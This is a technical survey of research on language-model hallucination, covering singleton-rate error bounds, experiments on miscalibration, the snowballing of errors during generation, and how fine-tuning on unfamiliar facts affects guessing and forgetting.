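The Good–Turing estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. Suppose a sample contains ten birthday notices: four for Ann, three for Ben, and one each for Cara, Dev and Eve. Three of the ten are for people who appear once, so the estimate is that 30% of future notices will be for someone not in the sample. The reasoning is that if we pick one of the ten notices at random, there is a three in ten chance that it is for someone who doesn't appear in the other nine, namely Cara, Dev or Eve.

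Ten notices are too few for a reliable estimate, but accuracy improves quickly as the sample grows. Kalai and colleagues cite a guarantee that an estimate from a million samples has a 99% probability of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth.

Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate. The later papers call it the singleton rate and define it as the number of prompts that are answered exactly once in the training data, not counting abstentions, divided by the number of training examples.

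The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose 1,000 birthday statements include 100 about each of eight celebrities and one about each of 200 other people. The singleton rate is 20%, even though 96% of the people appear only once. The predicted 20% error rate applies to questions that follow the same distribution, in which four out of five are about the celebrities.

The errors that the proof requires come from people the model never saw in training. The model can memorise every answer in its training data, including the singletons. Singletons matter because their number indicates how many more facts the sample missed. Real models may also fail to remember a fact after one exposure, but the bound doesn't depend on this separate source of error.

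### The bound with numbers

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that any training method that uses N examples produces, with a probability of at least 99%, a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. The constants are the same in the 2025 preprint and the 2026 version in *Nature*. By the same theorem, an efficient method can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about the singleton rate plus 13/√N. This model memorises every answer in the training data and spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers when asked about a person whose answer is not in the data. The table shows both results for a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates.

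| Training examples | Guaranteed error rate, before subtracting δ | Error rate of the calibrated method, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result in both papers as follows: if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is a fair approximation with a billion training examples, but with a million the theorem guarantees less than half that rate, and with 100,000 it guarantees nothing. If we apply the theorem to birthdays alone, only birthday statements count as examples, and there are far fewer of those than documents in the training data. A calibrated model's true error rate is probably still near 20% with these smaller numbers of examples, because the large correction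 to the bound comes from the method of proof.

Kalai and Vempala's original bound has different weaknesses. At the same 99% level, it is

err ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

With one right birthday for every 364 wrong ones, the third term of the original bound is 300/364, or 82%, so a monofact rate of 20% guarantees no errors at any sample size. The newer theorem reduces this term to about 0.5%. For lunches, where possible falsehoods far outnumber facts, the original bound is stronger at moderate sample sizes. With a million examples and the same 20% monofact rate, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 19.3% before miscalibration is subtracted, compared with about 8.2% for the newer theorem. However, the original bound uses a stricter measure of miscalibration, which covers the whole distribution and so may subtract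 more than δ.

### How well the premises hold

The argument assumes that the training data contains no errors. Every real training set contains some, but this weakens the argument little, because mistakes in the text should only add to the model's errors.

**The theorem assumes there are no clues to the answer.** It treats each right answer as a uniform random choice, independent of everything else. Real facts are seldom so arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala note that a model could guess the next lunch of someone who eats the same lunch every day. One fact can also imply another, since anyone who ate at a restaurant last Tuesday has eaten there at some point. Clues reduce errors but don't eliminate them. If they narrowed every unknown birthday to two equally likely dates, a calibrated model would be wrong about half of them, and the error rate would fall from 20% to about 10%.

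The newer theorem assumes that each fact has one wording, in a fixed format such as day-month. Kalai and colleagues say that several wordings per fact may lead to even more hallucinations, but they don't prove it. Kalai and Vempala avoid the assumption by defining calibration over claims, though they acknowledge that this is infeasible to compute for many models.

The validity test gives each possible error the same weight, so it works well when a model's errors are scattered but can miss errors concentrated on a few answers. Suppose a question has one valid answer and 364 errors, and a model assigns 40% probability to the valid answer and 60% to a single myth. The model classifies both as valid, so it mislabels only the myth, which makes up 1/728 of the test. Twice that is 1/364, and subtracting |V|/|E|, also 1/364, leaves a lower bound of zero. The value of δ is also zero, because the two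 answers hold all the probability in both the model and the text. The model is wrong 60% of the time, but the theorem guarantees only that its error rate is at least zero. The bound is still correct, but it can't account for popular myths.

**The same questions in training and use.** The error rate is an average over prompts distributed like the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it fails. Whether they are higher depends on what people ask. The error rate could be well below the singleton rate if users mostly ask about celebrities, and well above it if they mostly ask about themselves and their neighbours.

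The argument that δ should be small applies to maximum likelihood training, so it covers base models. RLHF has a different objective and can disturb calibration, as can decoding. The inequality holds for any distribution over answers, including those produced by low-temperature or greedy decoding, but we have no reason to expect δ to be small under either kind of decoding.

Adding more text in which people write "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem, according to a theorem by Kalai and colleagues that accounts for such text. If 30% of the answers to a question in the text are abstentions, a calibrated model will abstain on that question 30% of the time. This rate depends on what the writers knew, not on what the model has learned, so the model will still guess the other 70% of the time, even if it has never seen the answer.

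### Errors on facts that are well covered

Country capitals appear many times in any large training set, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound does not guarantee any errors about them. Models rarely get them wrong. Invented references to books and articles have been among the most notorious hallucinations, even though references should also have a low singleton rate. Authors publicise their work, and even an uncited paper tends to appear on a personal web page, in a CV and in several indexes.

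Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references may come from limited capacity, since a model has to store an enormous number of facts in its weights and references are only some of them. If so, a database lookup could correct these errors, even if developers built the database entirely from the training data, because that data already contains the right answers. Such a database could not supply a birthday that the training data lacks, so errors about birthdays would need a different remedy.

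The link to classification helps with such cases because it also applies when the model is too crude for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. It must give the same continuation probabilities to "She lost it and was completely out of" and to the same sentence beginning with "He", because both end in "out of". If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only options and the two sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on. The proof for this kind of multiple-choice question, with one right answer and no option to abstain, has no δ in it, so unlike the birthday errors, these errors do not go away if the model is miscalibrated.

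The miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" are a more recent example. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters hard to count. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. The error about Kalai's birthday has a different cause, too little training data about the date, which more reasoning would not fix.

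### Experiments on singletons and miscalibration

The bound is hard to test on a large commercial model because outsiders can't count how often each fact occurs in its training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, therefore built their own data and controlled how often each fact appeared in it.

The simplest models tested were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. Each model trained on 10,000 film records sampled from IMDb data. A record listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The model then generated 10,000 records, and any that did not match a real one counted as a hallucination. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

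The hallucination rate rose with the monofact rate, as the theory predicts, but was only about half as high. For Kalai and Vempala's bound to hold at the highest monofact rates, miscalibration must have been around 50% or more. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration also rose with the monofact rate. They say that they used the bound as a guide rather than testing it strictly, and that the exact coefficients varied a lot between models and datasets. The monofact rate therefore predicts the error rate poorly unless one also knows how miscalibrated the model is.

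They then made the bigram models miscalibrated on purpose. After training, they counted the word pairs in some of the training records one extra time, which made those records more probable and left the monofact rate unchanged. Counting 312 of the 5,000 training records again, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting all the records again had no effect, since doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

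In a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small transformer models on invented biographies with attributes such as a birth date, a home town and an employer. The models again hallucinated less when the training set had a lower monofact rate. In T5-Small, with a monofact rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training also cut hallucinations by roughly 40%.

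The result did not carry over to every model:

| Model | Repetition late in training | Repetition early in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | fewer hallucinations | little or no change | little or no change |
| GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large | more hallucinations | fewer (by 8–10%) | little or no change |

Both GPT-2 models generate text as today's chatbots do, by predicting each token from the previous ones. Their best result was much smaller, and late repetition made them worse. The bound does not explain this, because it has no term for a model's architecture or the order of its training data. Miao and Kearns suggest that the cause is a difference in how the two kinds of model process context, but they did not test this.

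The repetition reduced false statements in free text by 40%, but accuracy on direct questions, such as a request for a named person's birthday, stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition began. In the model trained without repetition, accuracy on these questions continued to improve slowly.

Miao and Kearns write in their introduction that hallucination fell significantly in 6 of 8 configurations, but the test they describe in the main text compares miscalibration before and after, and they were deliberately increasing miscalibration. They also propose a version of the bound for cases where the true distribution is unknown, which measures miscalibration on the training sample. This version can't hold for a model that only repeats its training data, because such a model would match the sample perfectly and never hallucinate, whatever the monofact rate. Measuring miscalibration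 on text the model has not seen would avoid the problem. Their own experiments are not affected, because they knew the true distribution.

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues say that this work "largely corroborates" the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration. The results do support the predicted direction of that relationship, at least for singletons. But the assessment isn't fully independent, since the journal lists Kalai and Vempala as reviewers of this work. The experiments also used small, old models and invented or highly structured facts, and the transformer results come from fine-tuning, whereas the theory is about pretraining.

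### Fewer falsehoods or wider coverage

Miao and Kearns explain the reduction as a shift of probability towards facts the model already holds with high confidence. Suppose half of a model's statements are facts it has learned and half are guesses, nearly all wrong. If repetition raises the learned share to 70%, the share of false statements falls from about 50% to about 30%, but only because the model states learned facts more often, without having learned any new ones. Miao and Kearns warn of this, and compare it to an experiment in which Anthropic amplified one internal feature of a Claude model until the model constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge.

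Separate theoretical work suggests that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. According to Kalai and colleagues, papers by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) formalise a conflict between consistency, which means never producing an invalid output, and breadth, which means being able to produce the full range of valid ones. For broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or suffer mode collapse, in which it stops producing some valid ones.

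In the example with 100 people, the model that spreads its probability evenly has full breadth because it can produce every correct birthday, but its error rate is 19.9%. The model that always abstains on the 20 unknown people is perfectly consistent but can never produce their birthdays. This would be a small loss for most users, since a correct date that appears once in 365 attempts is of little use. The trade-off would matter more in tasks such as fiction or brainstorming, where people want varied outputs.

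### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala's result applies only to calibrated models, and they explicitly reject reading it as a proof that hallucination is inevitable, although their title sounds like one. Other writers have claimed outright that hallucination is inevitable. In a later paper, Kalai and colleagues cite three examples, including a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues do call some errors "unavoidable", but only as a result of next-word pretraining.

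Kalai and colleagues refute the general claim with a simple counterexample, a system that has a calculator and a database of questions with known answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Their theorem implies that its δ must be large, and it is, because ordinary text contains far more than sums and answers from a database.

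Every system will face questions it can't answer, such as a request to decrypt a message without the key. This doesn't make hallucinations inevitable, because failing to answer is different from giving a false answer. In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, but say that hallucinations are avoidable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

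The reply is logically correct, but a database that rejects nearly every question is far from a useful assistant. A useful model would have to answer most questions and abstain on those it would get wrong, which requires some way to tell what it knows. The counterexample doesn't show how to train such a model, or how many correct answers it would withhold by mistake. Kalai and colleagues mention one relevant theoretical result, by Hanneke and colleagues (2018), who analysed a learner that can ask a person or another source whether an output is valid. This learner minimises hallucinations with a reasonable amount of data, but needs an impractical amount of computation. It relies on judgements about validity, which maximum likelihood training on ordinary text does not provide.

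## How one false token makes the next ones probable

A model writes an answer token by token, so an early mistake can affect every later token. The lower bound on errors does not describe this effect, because it treats an answer as a single draw from a distribution.

### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

In pretraining, the model predicts each token of a document from the real tokens before it. If it gives the real next token a low probability, the loss rises, but the next prediction starts from the real text again. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and it remains the standard method in Krishnamurthy's 2026 description of pretraining. When the model answers a question, it has no real text to return to, so it continues from a prefix it partly wrote. Exposure bias is the extra error this mismatch causes.

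The loss weights each prefix by how often it occurs in real text. A false sentence that nobody has written therefore has no weight, and the loss doesn't constrain what the model writes after it. The continuation then depends on how the model generalises from similar sentences.

*DistillLens* (2026), a paper on training small models to imitate larger ones, measures exposure bias by having the small model generate text freely and adding up how far its predictions diverge from the larger model's. It then subtracts the divergence expected without exposure bias. The result measures how far the small model departs from the larger one, which may itself be wrong.

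An obvious remedy is to train the model on prefixes it generated itself. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed choosing at random, at each position, between the real previous token and one sampled from the model, with the share of sampled tokens increasing during training. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) discussed this method under the heading "Symptomatic treatment".

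One difficulty is that the target still comes from the real text, even when the prefix no longer matches it. Suppose half of the texts say "Ulm, Germany" and half say "Vienna, Austria". If the model samples "Ulm" while training on a text about Vienna, the target for the country is still "Austria". If all prefixes come from the model, "Austria" is the target half the time after "Ulm", so the model minimizes its loss by giving "Austria" a probability of 50% there. With teacher forcing, it would have learned that "Germany" always follows "Ulm".

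### How an opening rules out "I don't know"

A model's first few words can be true and still rule out an honest answer. Suppose the earlier model, which gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% over the possible birthdays, now answers in full sentences. Every date answer begins with "She was born on", so the first token is "She" with probability 90% and "I" with probability 10%. Greedy decoding therefore picks "She" and can no longer produce "I don't know", no matter how the dates are split into tokens.

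The table shows how often each decoding method abstains or gives a false date, assuming the person is equally likely to have been born on any of the 365 days.

| Decoding | "I don't know" | False date |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 10% | 89.8% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 1.2% | 98.5% |
| Greedy | 0% | 99.7% |

Beam search, which keeps several partial answers and compares their total probabilities, could avoid this problem. If it kept enough partial answers, it would rank "I don't know", at 10%, above every complete date, at 0.25% each.

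### Why later text supports the falsehood

Suppose the model has written "She was born on 3 July", which is false. Texts are usually self-consistent, so an author who gives 3 July in the first paragraph rarely gives 15 June in the third. A model that has learned this will give "3 July" a high probability whenever the birthday comes up again. The date had a probability of 0.25% before the model wrote it and might have 95% afterwards, because most of the probability that was spread over many dates has moved to this one. If asked again in the same conversation, the model will probably repeat the date, but in a new conversation it will probably give a different one.

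The same tendency can produce false explanations. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before writing out any reasoning. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong, and both always followed a wrong answer with a justification for it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745 (the product is 9685). When asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it correctly answered that it was not.

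Zhang and colleagues checked the false claims in the other justifications the same way, each in a new session. ChatGPT rejected about two thirds of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues called this pattern snowballing because an early mistake led to others that the model would not otherwise make. They named exposure bias as the likely cause.

The percentages may partly reflect a bias towards one answer. All the questions in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that tended to give the opposite answer would score very badly. The correct answer to the follow-up questions about factors and flights was always "no", so a tendency to say "no" would make a model look better at recognising its mistakes. Both models are also long out of date.

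The first token was a particular problem because transformers, the networks behind these models, do a limited amount of computation per token. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that is too little to settle hard cases of the prime and flight questions in one step. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the error rates fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Some snowballing persisted, since 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors included a claim that it rejected when asked separately.

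### Tests of whether one error causes the next

To test whether an early error caused a later false claim, researchers have to change the error and see what happens to the rest of the answer. If the model rejects the claim in a new session, that doesn't prove the early error caused it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested whether early errors cause later ones in biographies written by GPT-4o. Accuracy fell with length, from 94.5% of claims in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. If early errors caused this drop, adding one should have made the rest of the biography less accurate. They made the first sentence false, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. The later sentences were 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original opening.

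Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model was mainly running out of facts it had learned well. Their evidence is that 400 words on one part of a person's life were 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than 400 words split between two parts. But little else in a biography depends on the birth date. Ford's films are the same whether he was born in 1942 or 1943, whereas a claim that 9677 is not prime has to be supported with a false factor.

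In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) collected 111 answers in which one of three chat models had stated a wrong fact on its own and built on it. They replaced that fact with the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. However, inserting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. The models also gave the right answer to only 2 of the 111 questions when asked afresh, so in nearly all cases the first error had not stopped them from using knowledge they would otherwise have used. Part of the improvement probably came from how the answers were selected, because each original continuation had built on an error and almost any new one was likely to look better.

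Sadi and colleagues also found that the training objective alone does not determine how strongly a false context affects a model. They compared Pythia models, which are transformers, with Mamba models, which process context differently but were trained on the same text with the same objective. They placed a false statement among true ones and asked about it. At 1.4 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood on 648 of 666 items and Mamba on only 186. At 2.8 billion, the gap was much smaller, with Pythia repeating it on 650 items and Mamba on 566. Some of this repetition came from following instructions, because the prompt included worked examples that asked for answers based only on the text.

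In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that snowballing gets worse as models grow. Chakrabarti tested Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off and used Claude to check each claim against the web. In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.71 times in the 8-billion-parameter model.

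The larger model was still more accurate in both situations. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one was 74% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger. Multiplying by each model's ratio puts the chance after an unsupported claim at roughly 80% for the smaller model and 50% for the larger. The larger model's ratio was higher because the chance after a supported claim fell proportionally more. These figures are correlations, and an answer that moves from familiar facts to obscure ones would produce runs of errors even if no error caused another. Chakrabarti tried to control for difficult topics by using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, but difficulty can also vary within an answer.

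The same study offers some evidence that errors vary less from sample to sample once a model has made an unsupported claim. In the four smallest models, entropy over meanings, which Farquhar and colleagues used as a warning sign, was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. Methods that look for disagreement between samples may therefore miss many of the later errors.

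### How small errors add up

Even without snowballing, longer answers have more opportunities for error. If each sentence independently has a 2% chance of being false, a 50-sentence answer has about a 64% chance of containing at least one falsehood (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If each false sentence also raised the chance that the next one is false to 50%, that 64% would not change, because the effect begins only after the first falsehood. But the average number of false sentences would rise from 1.0 to about 1.9.

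A similar calculation shows why a small training loss guarantees little about long texts. By the chain rule, the KL divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences for its tokens, each measured after a real prefix. If the average is 0.001 nats per token, 1,000 tokens have a divergence of 1 nat. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how different the model's texts can be from real ones:

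TV(p, p̂) ≤ √(KL(p‖p̂) / 2)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. For 1 nat, the limit is √0.5, or about 0.71, so the inequality would allow up to 71% of the model's texts to contain a falsehood even if real texts never did.

If the texts are always true, the limit tightens to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and a model can reach it. Moving 63% of the probability of every true text to false ones raises the loss by 1 nat, or only 0.001 nats per token for a 1,000-token text. This is the worst case, because the same increase could come entirely from differences in style.

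Cao and colleagues looked for accumulated error in real models by measuring entropy calibration. A model is calibrated if the entropy of the text it writes equals its log loss on human text. In base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. Cao and colleagues attribute this rise to the rare tokens a model occasionally produces, which make the context unfamiliar and the following predictions less certain.

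Larger models had almost the same problem with ordinary text. The gap between entropy and loss shrank with model size to the power of about −0.05, so a model ten times as large would have a gap only 11% smaller. For computer code the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would halve the gap. These figures don't measure falsehoods directly, because rising entropy is a sign of increasingly incoherent text, and a coherent but false explanation could have low entropy throughout.

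### Can models recover from their errors?

After writing a false sentence, a model can write "that's wrong" and try again, and reasoning models, which produce long working before they answer, often do. The compounding argument leaves this out because it assumes that a falsehood stays in the answer once written. If a model corrected 90% of its false sentences before giving its final answer, the chance that at least one remained in 50 sentences would fall from 64% to about 10%.

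Sadi and colleagues found no self-corrections in the 111 answers they studied, 21 of which came from a reasoning model. This is weak evidence against self-correction, because they had chosen answers that built on a wrong fact and removed those that hedged. Also, any mistake the reasoning model fixed while reasoning would not have appeared in its final answer.

Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit a mistake and revise its answer in a few cases. They suggest fine-tuning models on examples that contain a wrong solution, then an apology, then the right solution. Ordinary text probably contains few such examples, since writers tend to remove their mistakes before publishing.

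Kalai and colleagues make the more basic objection that errors arise because the model is fitted to the distribution of language, however it produces its words. They acknowledge the appeal of blaming hallucinations on openings such as "Adam Kalai was born on", which a model may have no valid way to complete. But they point out that any distribution over whole texts can be written as a series of next-word distributions, and that people also speak one word at a time.

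In the birthday example, sampling token by token at a temperature of 1 gives false dates exactly as often as drawing a whole answer at once from the same distribution. Teacher forcing has the same loss as training on whole texts, so it is not a flawed substitute. A model that matched real text perfectly would have no exposure bias.

However, Kalai and colleagues explicitly leave computation out of this argument. The order of words matters when an answer takes several steps to work out. Having GPT-4 write out its reasoning before its answer cut its error rate on Zhang and colleagues' questions from 83% to 4%, with no further training.

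## Fine-tuning on answers the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining. For an example answer y to a prompt x, the loss is −log p̂(y | x). This loss does not depend on whether the base model had already learned the fact in the answer.

But the loss is usually larger when the model lacks the fact. Suppose a model answers questions about obscure birthdays with "I don't know" 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over 365 dates. If the example answer is a date, the loss is −log(0.1/365), or 8.20 nats. Memorising the date would remove nearly all of this loss, but only for one example. If the model instead stops answering "I don't know" and spreads all its probability evenly over the dates, the loss falls to 5.90 nats on every example whose answer is a date. It has learned no birthdays, and it now gives a false date 99.7% of the time instead of about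 10%.

### Imitating what the writer knew

The best-known argument that fine-tuning teaches models to hallucinate comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a talk at Berkeley by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of stored facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that turns those facts into answers. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training on the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to output a fact it has stored. But if the graph lacks the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to make up a title.

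The argument has three premises:

1. The base model carries some information about whether it has a given fact.
2. Whether an example answers or declines depends on what its writer knew, which may differ from what the model has stored.
3. Fine-tuning makes the model imitate the examples, including the choice between answering and declining.

The result depends on how the writer's knowledge and the model's line up:

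| | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The example gives the answer | learns to state it | learns to guess |
| The example declines | learns to withhold it | learns to decline |

Checking the examples for accuracy doesn't solve the problem, since "Solo" is the right answer. To avoid it, the people writing the examples would have to know which facts the model has stored, and they usually don't. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when a small model is trained on the answers of a larger one, which has stored more facts. He proposed adding examples that express uncertainty, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to express it.

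The proposal depends on the first premise. If a model had no information about which facts it has learned, no examples or rewards could train it to decline only the questions it lacks the facts to answer.

### Signals for familiar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence of such information in base models. The study examined Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components that are each active only occasionally. It counted a film, city, song or basketball player as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Some components were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the components for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a non-existent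 film called "20 Angry Men".

The researchers then asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name component made the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly all of them, and removing the component made it decline far fewer. The effects were weaker in two larger models. Since the autoencoders were trained on the base model, the component must have existed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning apparently connected it to refusals.

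Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has a similar mechanism. When it continues a text, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it has no information about such a person. When it answers as an assistant, it says it can't find a record of him. Components that favour a "can't answer" response seem to be active by default in conversations with a user, and components for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. Artificially activating the "known answer" components makes the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

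However, a model can recognise a name without having the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous one that he didn't write. The components for familiar names were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The mechanism is only partly understood, because activating the "unknown name" components did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The first premise therefore holds, but the signal is crude and may fail for obscure facts about famous people.

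### What happens as a model learns unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of unknown facts by varying their share in the fine-tuning data. They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out which facts the model already had, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5, then sorted the facts into four groups:

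| Group | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | always right | not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | sometimes right | not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

The sorting seems to have worked, because fine-tuned models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. (The test questions did not appear in the fine-tuning data.)

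The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy was highest after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned all the examples, and its accuracy had dropped. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. When all of them were unknown, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

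Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear fit:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half therefore lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points, the same as the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%. Unknown examples did little harm before the model learned them. Removing them from the data made almost no difference if training stopped early, but prevented most of the later decline if training continued.

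Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data, though by less than half as much. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could cause errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers its stored knowledge did not support, as Schulman had predicted.

But a greater tendency to answer can't explain the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%, because the model answered every test question both before and after. The wrong answers must have become more probable than the right ones on some questions.

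That balance did change in a further experiment, which replaced the answers to the unknown half of the training examples with "I don't know". The table shows the results converted to shares of all test questions.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Stopping point | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
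| "I don't know" | early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Both versions used the same maximum likelihood loss, so the loss does not force a model to guess. Changing the example answers cut the number of false answers by more than half, but the model also declined some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

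A model that can't learn each unfamiliar answer can still lower its loss by learning what such answers tend to look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call the best response of this kind an intelligent "blind guess". It is the single distribution P that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar training examples:

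P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the target for example i. With maximum likelihood training, P_unf gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would default to this distribution on any unfamiliar question.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the target answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over the four letters, while the second's approached half B and half C. Only the unfamiliar examples differed between the training sets, so those examples must have caused the difference in predictions.

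A second experiment, on open trivia questions, is closer to Schulman's argument. One model was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more false answers as questions became less familiar. Another was trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, and it declined more often as questions became less familiar. A third was trained on "I don't know" equally often, but for randomly chosen questions. It declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate, so it declined some questions it could have answered correctly and guessed on some it couldn't.

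The random labels are an extreme version of the second premise, because they have no connection to what the model knows. A real writer's "I don't know" should coincide with the model's gaps more often than chance, because facts that few people know also tend to be rare in the training text. This would help less if writers looked up the answers or chose only questions they could answer.

### Why learning new facts damages old ones

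Kang and colleagues' result explains why a model guesses about unfamiliar things, but not why it would forget facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied this forgetting in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tracked its accuracy on other highly known facts left out of the fine-tuning data.

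Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93% within one or two passes, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, ending at 85–86% after learning new facts and at 95–97% without them.

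Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely, dropping from about 64% to 43% on "maybe known" facts in the smallest model. But training only on highly known facts cut accuracy on "weakly known" facts from roughly 16% to 5%. Gekhman and colleagues had similarly found higher overall accuracy after training on "maybe known" facts (43.6%) than on highly known ones (40.5%). Removing every uncertain fact from the training data is therefore not the best policy.

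Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting:

- **Behaviour.** The model learns to answer regardless of what it has stored, as Schulman argued. The damage should then be similar whatever the new facts are about.
- **Capacity.** New facts use up limited storage and displace old ones, so the damage should grow with their number.
- **Interference.** New facts alter the stored versions of similar facts, so the damage should depend on how similar they are.

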